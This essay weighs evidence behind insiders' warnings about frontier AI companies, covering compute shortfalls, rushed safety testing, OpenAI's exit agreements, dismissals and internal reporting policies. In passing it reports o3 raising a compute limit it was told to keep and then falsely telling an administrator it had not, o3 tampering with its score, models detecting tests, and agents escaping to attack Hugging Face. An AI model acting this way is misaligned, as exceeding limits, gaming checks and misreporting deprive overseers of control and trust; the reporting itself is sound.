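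It is less certain that OpenAI broke its promise, because nobody had defined what it meant. One of Kahn's sources said that the team never learned how the company would count the 20 per cent. It might have meant 5 per cent in each of four years, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. Under the second schedule, OpenAI was not yet late when it disbanded the team after ten months. But if OpenAI had planned to provide most of the computing power in the fourth year, it had little reason to disband the team in the first. Kahn does not cite any allocation records, which would settle the matter.

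Two people have supported the complaint under their own names. Leike wrote when he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Saunders (2024), in *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, told a US Senate subcommittee that the team's leaders and many of its key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. Saunders saw part of this first-hand as a member of the team, but he left three months before it ended.

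Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of OpenAI, writes in *What former employees of OpenAI are worried about* that three people who had left the company since November 2023 also told him it had made promises and not kept them. Saunders was one of the three, so this adds less than it seems to. Unnamed sources in other articles may overlap too, so Kahn's six, the Washington Post's three and the Financial Times' eight may not be seventeen different people.

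OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions, but Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, replied publicly to Leike. They thanked him and said that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They also put more weight on testing the models OpenAI was developing than on theories about how to make future ones safe. That view might justify giving less computing power to a team that studied machines nobody had built. It is a weaker defense because OpenAI had promised the team computing power, and Kahn quotes nothing from either man about the shortfall.

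Competition may not have been the main cause of the shortage. Five of Kahn's sources said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a board member, voted to fire Altman. Altman returned within days, and the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source disagreed, saying the problem had existed from the start. If the five are right, the shortage came partly from a quarrel among the company's leaders, which could have happened even without competitors.

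Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of resigning, which is a reason for some caution about his criticism. Fortune (2024) suggested that OpenAI's growing problems with trust might be helping rivals recruit, so Anthropic stood to gain from what he said. But Kahn's sources told the same story, and several of them feared for their jobs or equity at OpenAI. A researcher who thinks his employer neglects safety would also tend to move to a company he thinks does better, so Leike's move is roughly what one would expect if he meant what he wrote.

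### Staff whom managers overruled or ignored

The most serious evidence of this kind comes from emails. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two OpenAI employees wrote to top executives months before the Hugging Face incident, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the company's newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models would come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no further protections.

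The New York Times saw these messages, so the account doesn't depend only on the employees' memories. It also connects a schedule to a refused precaution more directly than any of the complaints about testing time do. But it doesn't show that better monitoring would have stopped the agents. Launch dates also don't always result from competition, since companies with no close competitor set deadlines and are reluctant to miss them.

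In the same article, which DT Next reprinted, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for them. He acknowledged a need "to move faster" on security.

Independent security researchers also told the newspaper that they had found bugs that let them read OpenAI employees' internal communications, and that the company at first disregarded their reports. Pusateri said the company had acted on the reports immediately. Saunders had described a similar problem in his 2024 testimony, saying that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. These were different weaknesses two years apart, so the later ones do not prove his claim, but they do make it easier to believe that security was not a priority. Some of the outside critics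 sell security services, but the researchers who found the bugs were not former employees with a grievance.

Staff departures from OpenAI provide other evidence. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time", Fortune reported. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left four months earlier, estimated in August 2024 that nearly half of the staff who had once worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had gone. Besides Sutskever and Leike, Fortune named eight people who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman. This list confirms that many people left, but not why. Good AI researchers get many job offers, and Sutskever has never publicly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety.

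Reorganisations can also make it hard for staff to find out whether anyone is overruling them. In April 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete, an online publication, that the company's Safety Advisory Group had been under a new leader for two months. A former employee told Obsolete that information about safety procedures was so scattered that "I could never really tell what we had promised", or whether the company had done it. This limits whistleblowing, because employees need to know what the company promised before they can report that it broke a promise.

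Robinson oversaw the safety reports for many launches, so he is unusually well placed to judge how much care went into them. He mainly objects to iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems appear. He wrote that the time for trial and error was over, and that AI now needs safeguards more like those in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI told Reuters that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. The two statements are compatible, because a company can pause when it sees a problem and still release systems before it has had time to find their problems.

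Two resignations in February 2026 revealed much less than the headlines suggested. In one, Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, wrote that "the world is in peril" and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He gave no example, and Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he gave no specific reason for leaving. His letter doesn't make clear whether he had seen managers overrule safety staff or meant something more personal.

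Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI in the same week, was more specific, but she wrote about advertising. She argued in The New York Times that people tell ChatGPT their medical fears and their troubles at home, and that a business built on advertising would have reasons to manipulate them. According to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*, OpenAI had already said it was exploring new sources of revenue, and it did not respond to a request for comment on her essay. The advertising plan was therefore public, and Hitzig inferred the harm from Facebook's history. CNN (2026) placed both departures in a wave of researchers "loudly ringing the alarm bell", but neither researcher reported that a test had been cut or a safeguard refused. Hitzig's essay shows a company under commercial pressure, which is not the same as a race to build more powerful AI.

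### Forecasts of catastrophe

The warnings that attract the most attention are about what will happen if companies continue as they are. Most concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and left in April 2024 because he had lost trust in its leaders' ability to handle AGI responsibly. He said the company was "recklessly racing" to build it first. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* looked for concrete allegations behind that summer's warnings and found one specific complaint from him, about Microsoft's release of GPT-4 in Bing. Microsoft at first denied the allegation. His loss of trust presumably came from many things he saw over two years, but outsiders can't check a general impression as they can a single event.

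Steven Adler spent four years at OpenAI and led safety work on product launches. In January 2025 he announced that he had left, and called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble, with huge downside". He wrote that no company knew how to solve alignment, the problem of keeping AI in line with human goals and values, and he thought faster racing made it less likely that anyone would solve it in time. He described no particular failure at OpenAI, and his argument is nearly the same as the theory of racing in the previous section. His work on launches makes him a good witness to pressure at OpenAI, but he had no special view of what its rivals were doing.

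Saunders told the Senate that AGI could plausibly arrive in as little as three years, or by September 2027. Part of his evidence was OpenAI's o1, which had just reached gold-medal standard in an international computing competition that he had spent years training for at school. OpenAI announced o1 seven months after he resigned, so he was relying on public results.

He also warned the senators that AI systems might carry out cyberattacks on their own, and less than two years later OpenAI's agents did so at Hugging Face. The attack was not the catastrophe he feared. But in 2024 many people would have called the idea of such an attack science fiction, so his being right is a reason to take the rest of his testimony more seriously.

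Jacob Coxon reached far more people than any of the other insiders. His resignation post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Fortune (2026). He had spent three years on the first and largest stage of training models, at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He said he had seen first-hand how fast the models were improving. He also told Axios it was "a daily fact" that models detected when someone was testing them (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026).

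In the same interview, he acknowledged that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He feared that pressure to race would force a company to "cut corners" in the future. He also thought that Anthropic's staff could be excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China, and that this paranoia helped to justify pressing on. His claim that neither company is acting responsibly is therefore a judgement about building such systems at all. Neither company answered NPR's request for comment.

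Coxon's claim about what his colleagues believe has much better support. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who both lead research teams at Anthropic, publicly confirmed that people who build AI think it could kill everyone. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Marks also said companies carry on because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. But Hubinger wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, which is hard to reconcile with Coxon's view that it was gambling with people's lives.

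Insiders also disagree about how seriously executives take the risks. Marks wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned, and Coxon had heard executives express fear in private. But several employees Mills interviewed for her November report thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and feared they would choose profits over safety. The two accounts may describe different people. An executive who is afraid but feels unable to stop behaves much like one who is indifferent, and outsiders have no good way to find out what executives believe in private.

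Mills cites at least two dozen sources, the most for any of these warnings, but names none of them, and some worked outside the two companies. The sources agreed that the most advanced unreleased models were very hard to control in tests, but disagreed about whether researchers could fix the problem. Anthropic's spokesperson conceded that keeping a model inside the company did not make it safe, and said Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

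Public documents show weaker versions of the deception that Mills's sources describe. In a test published in OpenAI's o3 system card, Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception, gave o3 an allowance of 100 computing credits and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500. When an administrator asked about this, o3 reported that it had stayed within the original allowance. Apollo had strongly nudged the model towards its goal, and Apollo thought o3 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming. Still, the example makes it more credible that stronger models sometimes give their monitors a false account of what they are doing.

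A forecast of extinction is much harder to check than a forecast of cyberattacks. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10 per cent and another puts it at 1 per cent. The first therefore gives survival a probability of 90 per cent and the second 99 per cent. Ten years without extinction would be very weak evidence for the second forecast, favouring it by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1. Only extinction could clearly support the first forecast, and nobody would be left to use that evidence.

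Forecasts with earlier dates are easier to judge, and some have failed. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalls hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that the company was months away from AI that would improve itself without limit, but the prediction was wrong. One vaguely remembered prediction is weak evidence about anyone else's, but it is a reminder that working at a company does not make a person good at predicting timelines.

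### Whether the warnings are marketing

Critics suspect that talk of catastrophe is a form of advertising, and their suspicion has some logic. If a company's own staff believe its product could end the world, investors may conclude that it is extraordinarily powerful and want a share of it. The suspicion was around well before Coxon resigned. The Decoder's 2024 coverage of the GPT-4o tests mentioned the view that AI safety was mainly a marketing function. Much more money was at stake by September 2026, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion and OpenAI was reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion.

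The suspicion fits some warnings better than others. Current Anthropic researchers who say publicly that AI might kill everyone, and that their company is trying its best, are saying something close to the company's own message. Anthropic has long presented itself as the most safety-conscious of the leading companies, so fear of AI can make it look better than its rivals. Hubinger's and Marks's posts therefore do the company less harm than similar posts would do to a company with a different reputation, though this doesn't show that either of them was insincere.

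It does not fit Coxon's conduct very well. He left Anthropic two months before any of his equity would have vested, and pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. He still holds equity in OpenAI, which in theory gives him a reason to talk up AI, but his post also accused OpenAI of acting irresponsibly, which would be an odd way to promote its shares. On the day Mills's report appeared, Anthropic's shares fell below their IPO price in premarket trading, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Share prices fall for many reasons, and this was only one morning, but a fall is not what one would expect if investors had taken the report as good news.

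The suspicion is least plausible for complaints about past events, because these make a company look careless rather than powerful. A marketing department would not want the public to know that OpenAI planned a launch party before its safety tests, turned down its safety team's requests for chips, or told worried employees to keep to the schedule. OpenAI disputed the complaint about GPT-4o and stayed silent about the chips.

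A speaker's motive also can't settle whether a statement is true. Suppose that every Anthropic researcher who forecasts extinction secretly hopes to raise the share price. METR would still have had 15 days, The New York Times would still have seen the emails, and o3 would still have tampered with its score in 5 of 24 attempts. Motive matters most for forecasts, because there is nothing else to judge them by.

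### Who speaks and who stays quiet

Insiders who give warnings may not be typical of their colleagues, even if they are all sincere. People who think their employer is reckless are more likely to resign, and people who resign in protest are more likely to make the news. Researchers who find the testing adequate and stay in their jobs rarely get coverage. The preparedness team member who defended the GPT-4o tests is one of the few exceptions in these stories, and he appeared only because reporters had asked about a complaint. NPR found that many AI researchers, though not all, share Coxon's concerns or have similar ones. The Washington Post noted that many regard human extinction as a speculative worry that distracts from more pressing harms.

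Some worried employees also stay quiet because they fear retaliation. It is hard to guess whether they outnumber the contented employees who don't appear in the news.

A survey of staff at frontier AI companies could show how widespread concern about risk is, if it used a random sample and protected respondents' names. No such survey seems to have been published. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders with concerns, has surveyed employees of these companies, but according to Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, the purpose was to understand the barriers potential whistleblowers face, not how dangerous employees think the work is. The petition of July 2026 had more than 1,300 signatures, which shows that more than a handful of people are concerned. It doesn't show how common that concern is, because a petition counts only the people who agree with it.

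The nearest substitute is a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. Nolan reports that the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI at 5 per cent, or 10 per cent when asked specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade is therefore above the typical answer, but not far above it. The survey is four years old, and most of its respondents had probably never worked at a frontier AI company. Still, it weakens the idea that only a few unusually anxious people, the ones willing to resign, believe such things.

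### How far the evidence supports each kind of claim

The claim that OpenAI has hurried safety work to meet launch dates has good support. Both sides confirm the single week of safety testing for GPT-4o, and reporters have seen the emails about monitoring. The claim that OpenAI gave Superalignment too little computing power is nearly as well supported, because several sources agree and nobody has denied it, although the records haven't been published. The 2025 reports of shorter testing have somewhat weaker support. They come from one newspaper's unnamed sources, and OpenAI's documents confirm some of the details but don't show that the tests were inadequate.

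It is less clear how much of this was due to competition. Altman's response to DeepSeek and the testers' explanations suggest that pressure from rivals played a part. The Superalignment shortage seems to have come at least partly from a quarrel inside the company. A reasonable guess is that competition made OpenAI's existing habits worse, but nobody has seen how the company would behave without competitors.

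Nearly all the detailed evidence concerns OpenAI, so it doesn't show how every company in the race behaves. Sharma and Coxon left Anthropic without describing any safeguard it had skipped. Staff at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have said much less in public about how their employers test models, perhaps because those companies are more careful or because their employees are less willing to speak out. Kokotajlo, who criticizes OpenAI for very bad security and sloppy training, thinks the other companies are not much better.

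The forecasts of catastrophe are good evidence only of what some of the best-informed people believe. Those beliefs are worth knowing about, because senior researchers in most industries do not say publicly that their work might kill everyone. But a regulator who wanted to act on an insider's warning would find the two employees' emails much more useful than any estimate of the chance of extinction.

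## What speaking out can cost an employee: exit agreements, equity and dismissal

Staff with inside evidence have usually signed contracts limiting what they may reveal, and much of their pay comes as equity in the company they would be criticising. Until May 2024, employees who resigned from OpenAI risked losing equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company.

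### How OpenAI's exit process worked

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, which gave holders a share of the company's future profits. Business Insider reported that an employee's pay included a $300,000 salary and units worth about $500,000 a year, so units made up more than 60 per cent of the total.

Under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the contract for a holding company that handled staff equity, each grant of units normally vested over four years. The first quarter vested after one year, and the rest vested in equal monthly instalments. Someone who left after exactly two years had earned half the grant and lost the other half. Losing unvested equity on leaving is normal in the technology industry, but OpenAI was unusual because it also put vested equity at risk.

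The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed this in May 2024 in two articles for Vox, beginning with *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (Piper, 2024). The exit letter and release that OpenAI (2024) gave to departing staff show how the process worked:

1. The letter gave a resigning employee 60 days to sign a release of claims in order to keep any vested units.
2. The release had a much shorter deadline of its own. It became void unless the employee signed it within seven days.
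3. By signing, the employee gave up every legal claim against OpenAI that the law allowed a person to give up, including claims about whistleblowing and retaliation. The employee also promised not to make disparaging statements about OpenAI to anyone. This promise had no end date.
4. The employee promised to keep the terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family. If one of them told somebody else, the employee was liable.
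5. If an employee signed and then broke these promises, OpenAI could claim damages and take back the units. If an employee didn't sign within the 60 days, the 2023 agreement reduced the units to zero.

In return, the employee got only the units that had already vested. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

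New employees had little chance of foreseeing this. The 2023 agreement required departing employees to sign "a general release of claims" in a form acceptable to the company. Most people would read that as a promise not to sue, and the passage did not mention criticism. Former employees who had signed the full release could not warn their old colleagues, because its terms were secret.

The wording covered statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", so a former employee could have argued that it didn't cover a sober warning about safety. But they would have had to argue this before a private arbitrator, pay half the cost of the arbitration, and risk losing their units and paying OpenAI's legal fees. The release allowed former employees to give information to government agencies, so it restricted public warnings much more than reports to regulators.

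OpenAI pressed former employees to sign exit agreements quickly, and most did. According to Vox, one employee asked for another week to review the documents, and a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and was told that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity".

OpenAI made a different threat to one person who refused to sign and sought a lawyer's advice. It told him that unless he signed, he could not take part in future tender offers, in which a private company lets people sell their equity. OpenAI could still truthfully say that it hadn't taken his equity, but because the company was not listed on a stock market, he might have had to wait years to turn it into cash.

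The 2023 agreement also let OpenAI choose who could sell in a tender offer. The company could buy out a former employee's units at market value at any time, ending their share in any later growth. It could also remove a holder whose continued membership it judged "materially adverse" to its interests, and then cancel the units.

### Kokotajlo's choice

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. His vested equity was worth nearly $2 million, and he estimated that it made up at least 85 per cent of his family's wealth. On those figures, losing it would have left the family with no more than about $350,000.

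He refused because he wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI later, although he wrote at the time that he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. Refusing put most of his family's money at risk but gave him no right to reveal the company's secrets, because he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

Most people signed, for understandable reasons. An employee with $2 million in vested units who saw only a 10 per cent chance that OpenAI would carry out its threat would still face an expected loss of $200,000 by refusing. If the employee also doubted that criticism would change anything, there was little reason to take that risk.

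Piper's first article reported that Kokotajlo had to surrender his equity. OpenAI then said that it had never cancelled anyone's vested units and never would, even if the person had not signed, so he kept his equity. He could not have known this when he refused to sign, and neither could the people who signed. OpenAI's claim that it never took anyone's equity may be true, but the threat of losing it could still pressure people to sign.

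### What OpenAI withdrew and what it kept

Sam Altman apologised on 18 May 2024, the day after Piper's first article. He wrote that he had not known about the provision and that the episode was one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed running openai". Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

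Vox found signatures that make these explanations harder to believe. Altman had signed the 2023 agreement in three places, though a chief executive may not read every clause of a long contract, and the one that cancelled units was on page 51. Kwon had signed the exit letter, which is short and states the 60-day condition in one plain sentence. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked how the clauses had got into the agreement without Altman's knowledge.

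On 22 May, OpenAI went further, saying it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit documents and releasing former employees from the promises they had made "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". In a mutual agreement, the company has also promised not to criticise the employee. OpenAI sent former employees a memo confirming that they would not lose their vested units, whether or not they had signed.

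| What the documents allowed OpenAI to do | OpenAI's position in May 2024 |
|---|---|
| Cancel the vested units of someone who did not sign | It never had and never would |
| Take back the units of someone who signed and then criticised it | It released former staff from the promise, except in mutual agreements |
| Keep a former employee out of tender offers | It expected former employees to stay eligible, but did not promise this |
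| Buy out a former employee's units at market value | Its statement did not cover this |
| Enforce secrecy about company information | It kept these terms |

Vox urged OpenAI to promise not to exclude critics from tender offers. That June, CNBC reported that the company had agreed to let former employees sell shares on the same terms as current employees.

At first it was hard to tell how many people OpenAI had released from the old terms. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post from the end of May 2024, estimates that those terms had covered hundreds of former employees and points out that few had publicly confirmed their release. The title refers to "warrant canaries", notices in which companies stated that they had never had to hand over customers' data. A company under a secret order could not announce it, but it could take down the notice. Similarly, former OpenAI employees still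 bound by the old terms couldn't say so. Those who stayed silent might have been bound, or might have had nothing to say.

By the following year, at least some of them felt free to speak. Fortune (2025) reported in April that 12 former employees had asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing the company of abandoning its nonprofit roots. Under the old terms, they might have lost their equity for filing such a brief.

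### The complaint to the securities regulator

One or more anonymous whistleblowers complained about OpenAI's contracts to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes a letter of 1 July 2024 to the agency's chair, Gary Gensler, which refers to a formal complaint they had recently filed. They wanted the SEC to find out whether OpenAI had illegally stopped its staff from speaking about the risks of AI. KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from a law firm that represents whistleblowers, presents the contracts' illegality as settled, although a complaint can only allege it.

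The exit release partly supports the complaint. Former employees who signed it could still give information to any state or federal agency, but they gave up any money they might receive for taking part in an agency's investigation. The SEC pays some whistleblowers a share of the penalties it collects, so employees who signed had less reason to risk reporting.

Senator Chuck Grassley obtained a copy of the letter and wrote to Altman about it on 1 August. Grassley (2024) was concerned that the agreements might be stopping OpenAI's staff from making protected disclosures to regulators, which the law forbids employers to punish. Grassley's letter covered employment and severance contracts as well as non-disclosure terms, so the dispute went beyond the exit document Vox had published, and withdrawing the non-disparagement clause did not settle it.

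### Anthropic's own agreements

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement agreements, though on milder terms. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote on an online forum in 2024 that the company had never tied them to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said this practice conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June, less than two weeks after OpenAI's reversal. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that he regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point".

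A critic on the forum replied that the agreements he knew of had clearly forbidden staff to mention that they existed. McCandlish later replied that Anthropic was not claiming it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement. It was releasing people from the secrecy, he said, but would still honour its other obligations, such as those in mutual agreements.

Anthropic had also used secret promises not to criticise it, at least in some severance agreements. But an employee who refused Anthropic's terms presumably gave up a severance payment, which is extra money offered on leaving, while one who refused OpenAI's risked pay they had earned over several years.

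### What the companies require now

Employment contracts are private, so outsiders can't easily establish what any frontier AI company asks of its staff today. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the best evidence is still their 2024 promises to remove non-disparagement clauses from their standard exit documents. Both made exceptions for mutual agreements. OpenAI has since reorganised its corporate structure, so the powers in its 2023 agreement may have changed. It also has an *Arbitration Agreement* for job applicants. Such agreements send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court.

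No comparable exit documents from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI seem to have become public. This is only weak evidence that their terms are better, since OpenAI's process ran for about five years before outsiders learned of it, and they did so only because former employees gave the documents to a reporter.

### Pressures that need no special clause

Speaking out can be expensive even at a company that has dropped every non-disparagement clause, because employees who resign or lose their jobs still forfeit their unvested equity, as Jacob Coxon did at Anthropic. The sums have grown greatly. OpenAI was worth about $80 billion in May 2024 and reportedly hoped for more than $1 trillion by the autumn of 2026. A stake worth $2 million at the lower valuation would be worth $25 million at $1 trillion, before dilution by new shares.

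Vested equity can also keep people quiet while they wait to sell it. Fortune (2026) interviewed Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who had just started a company and was worried about vested OpenAI equity he could not yet sell, which he called "this huge proportion of my net worth". He wasn't complaining about retaliation, but someone in his position has good reason to stay on friendly terms with a former employer. A stock-market listing eventually solves the problem by letting people sell to anyone. It may worsen the problem at first, because staff usually have to wait several months after a listing before they can sell, and a frightening public statement during the wait could lower the share price for them and all their old colleagues.

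Confidentiality terms probably limit what insiders disclose more than non-disparagement terms do. OpenAI's 2024 release agreement defined its proprietary information to include "policies, operational procedures, staffing, practices", and even "philosophies". Former employees could not reveal this information without written consent from the chief operating officer. Under that definition, a tester who told a reporter that a safety test had taken only a week would be breaking the agreement. This may be one reason most of the detail about rushed tests and missing computing power comes from anonymous sources. Releasing staff from non-disparagement agreements freed them to give opinions, but did much less to let them disclose facts that a regulator could check.

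Foreign employees have more to lose. Someone working in the United States on an H-1B visa, a common visa for skilled workers, usually has at most 60 days after losing a job to find another employer, change immigration status or leave the country. This risk can discourage employees from speaking out even if the company never threatens them, especially if they have children at school in the country.

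It is less clear that critics become unemployable. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and each might hesitate to hire someone who had leaked another's secrets. But Jan Leike's public criticism of OpenAI did not stop Anthropic from hiring him. Companies seem willing to hire a well-known researcher who criticises a rival without revealing anything confidential. A junior employee who leaked documents would probably find it much harder to get hired.

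### Two disputed dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, in the spring of 2024. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* summarises Aschenbrenner's account of the dismissal. Aschenbrenner had declined to sign the staff letter demanding that the board resign after it fired Altman. He also wrote a memo criticising OpenAI's cybersecurity as terrible, and got no response. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board, and the company reprimanded him for doing so. He says that OpenAI then looked for a reason to dismiss him and settled on a charge of leaking. According to him, the material he was accused of leaking contained nothing confidential, and sharing it was normal practice at the company.

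Mowshowitz warns that Aschenbrenner's account is only one side of the story, and that OpenAI had not replied more than a week after he gave it. OpenAI later told The New York Times that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised had not led to his dismissal, and it disputed his description of its security. William Saunders' testimony about weak access controls makes Aschenbrenner's memo more credible. But Aschenbrenner could have been right about security and still have broken a rule about confidential information. To judge the dismissal, an outsider would need to see what he shared and learn whether colleagues had shared similar things and kept their jobs.

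OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, in January 2026, after a leave of absence. She had opposed its plan for an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce sexual content. *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim* (Thubron, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that a male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination. OpenAI said that she had made valuable contributions and that her dismissal was unrelated to her views on adult mode or any other issue she had raised. Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false".

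Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* calls the dismissal "shady" but relies on the same Wall Street Journal report, so it is not separate evidence of retaliation. OpenAI shelved adult mode indefinitely in March. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes this to resistance from many people inside and around the company. That resistance suggests that Beiermeister's objection was reasonable, but not that OpenAI fired her for it. If other staff objected just as strongly and kept their jobs, that would count somewhat against retaliation, although a vice president in charge of product policy could obstruct a launch in ways that they could not.

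### Why outsiders can rarely identify retaliation

A third case shows how little a company's explanation of a dismissal may reveal. On 2 October 2026 RTL's *OpenAI entlässt 3 Sicherheitsforscher* (2026) reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers whose job was to examine its recent incidents with escaped AI systems. OpenAI accused them of abusing trust that was essential to its work. A company could say this about a researcher who sold secrets to a rival or about one who told a journalist that the company was hiding another incident, though the public would judge the two very differently.

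A dismissal can be retaliation even if the company's stated reason for it is true. If confidentiality rules cover a company's practices and philosophies, many employees will break them at some point, perhaps by describing their work too freely to a friend. A manager who wants to remove a critic can order a leak investigation and has a fair chance of finding a real violation. To judge whether the dismissal was retaliation, outsiders would need to know whether the company would have investigated or dismissed someone who had done the same thing without criticising it. The company has records that could help establish this, but little reason to publish them.

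People can also mistake a justified dismissal for retaliation. Some employees who criticise their employer also leak secrets, mistreat colleagues or do poor work, and their criticism shouldn't protect them from the consequences. An employee who expects to be dismissed may raise a safety concern first so that the dismissal looks like punishment. Near and Miceli's definition of whistleblowing doesn't require the whistleblower to be a good colleague.

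Suppose 200 employees of a company have criticised its safety work, and the company normally dismisses 5 per cent of its staff each year for unrelated reasons. It would dismiss about ten of the critics that year even without retaliating. If it dismissed 20, about half of the dismissals would probably be retaliation, but an outsider couldn't tell which ones. Outsiders don't have these totals for real companies. They have a few cases that reached the press, mostly because the person was senior or willing to talk.

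A court case could reveal much more, because each side can usually demand the other's messages and personnel records. But OpenAI's 2024 release agreement required disputes to go to private arbitration, and former employees who signed it also gave up, as far as the law allowed, their right to claim retaliation.

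## How concerns are raised inside the companies

An employee who can't risk going public can still raise a concern inside the company, where someone may fix the problem before it does harm. Suppose an engineer discovers that a model will launch in ten days without a test that the company's safety framework requires. This should be an easy case because colleagues can check the engineer's claim, but the report could still fail in several ways.

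### A missing test at OpenAI

OpenAI prefers that employees first raise safety concerns in the ordinary meetings where staff plan research and launches, because safety questions usually need a lot of context. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (OpenAI, 2026), dated 12 January 2026, offers two other routes for employees who have tried this or are afraid to: the Compliance team and the Integrity Line, a reporting system that accepts anonymous reports and lets Compliance reply without learning who sent them.

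Compliance then has to decide whether the report is about misconduct or an AI safety concern, because the policy treats the two differently. A missing test could be either. OpenAI gives failure to comply with its safety framework as an example of a safety concern, but it counts an intentional violation of its testing policies as misconduct. The engineer may not know whether someone left the test out on purpose.

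- If Compliance treats the report as misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge it within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who collects documents and interviews the people involved. The engineer should normally get an update within 30 days.
- If Compliance treats the report as a safety concern, it discusses the matter with experts in the subject. It may then alert senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, or it may conclude that the right people are already dealing with the decision. OpenAI writes that this process is "not considered a formal investigation". The policy sets no deadline for it, but Compliance tells the engineer when the review is over.

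Many safety concerns are disagreements about how much risk is acceptable, and researchers might argue less freely if any argument could start an investigation of their colleagues. That is one reason to treat safety concerns more gently. But some concerns are about questions of fact, such as whether a required test took place, which an investigator with the documents could settle quickly.

Neither procedure delays the launch. Under OpenAI's safety framework, the company's leaders decide whether to launch, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, and the board can overrule them. With ten days left before the launch, an investigator could meet every deadline and still give the engineer the first real update 20 days after it.

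The review can also fail when the people in charge already know about a concern, because it is meant to establish whether the right decision makers had enough information. The two employees who asked OpenAI's executives for better monitoring before the Hugging Face incident were in this position. The executives told them that the tests had to go ahead. A review of this kind might have found nothing wrong, since the employees had reached the right decision makers.

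Anonymity helps less when few people know about the problem. OpenAI says it has no access to the data that would identify someone who reports anonymously through the Integrity Line. But if only four engineers know about a missing test, and one of them has already complained about it in a meeting, their manager can guess who reported it without that data.

OpenAI forbids retaliation, which it defines to include isolating someone or reducing their responsibilities. The definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management", so an employee who got a poor review after complaining would have to argue that the review wasn't honest.

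### The same report at Anthropic

Anthropic's published policy covers only failures to follow its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, such as a missing test. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), staff could report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting tool, when the policy was published. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, who was also the company's chief science officer. Reports about Kaplan's own conduct went to Anthropic's president.

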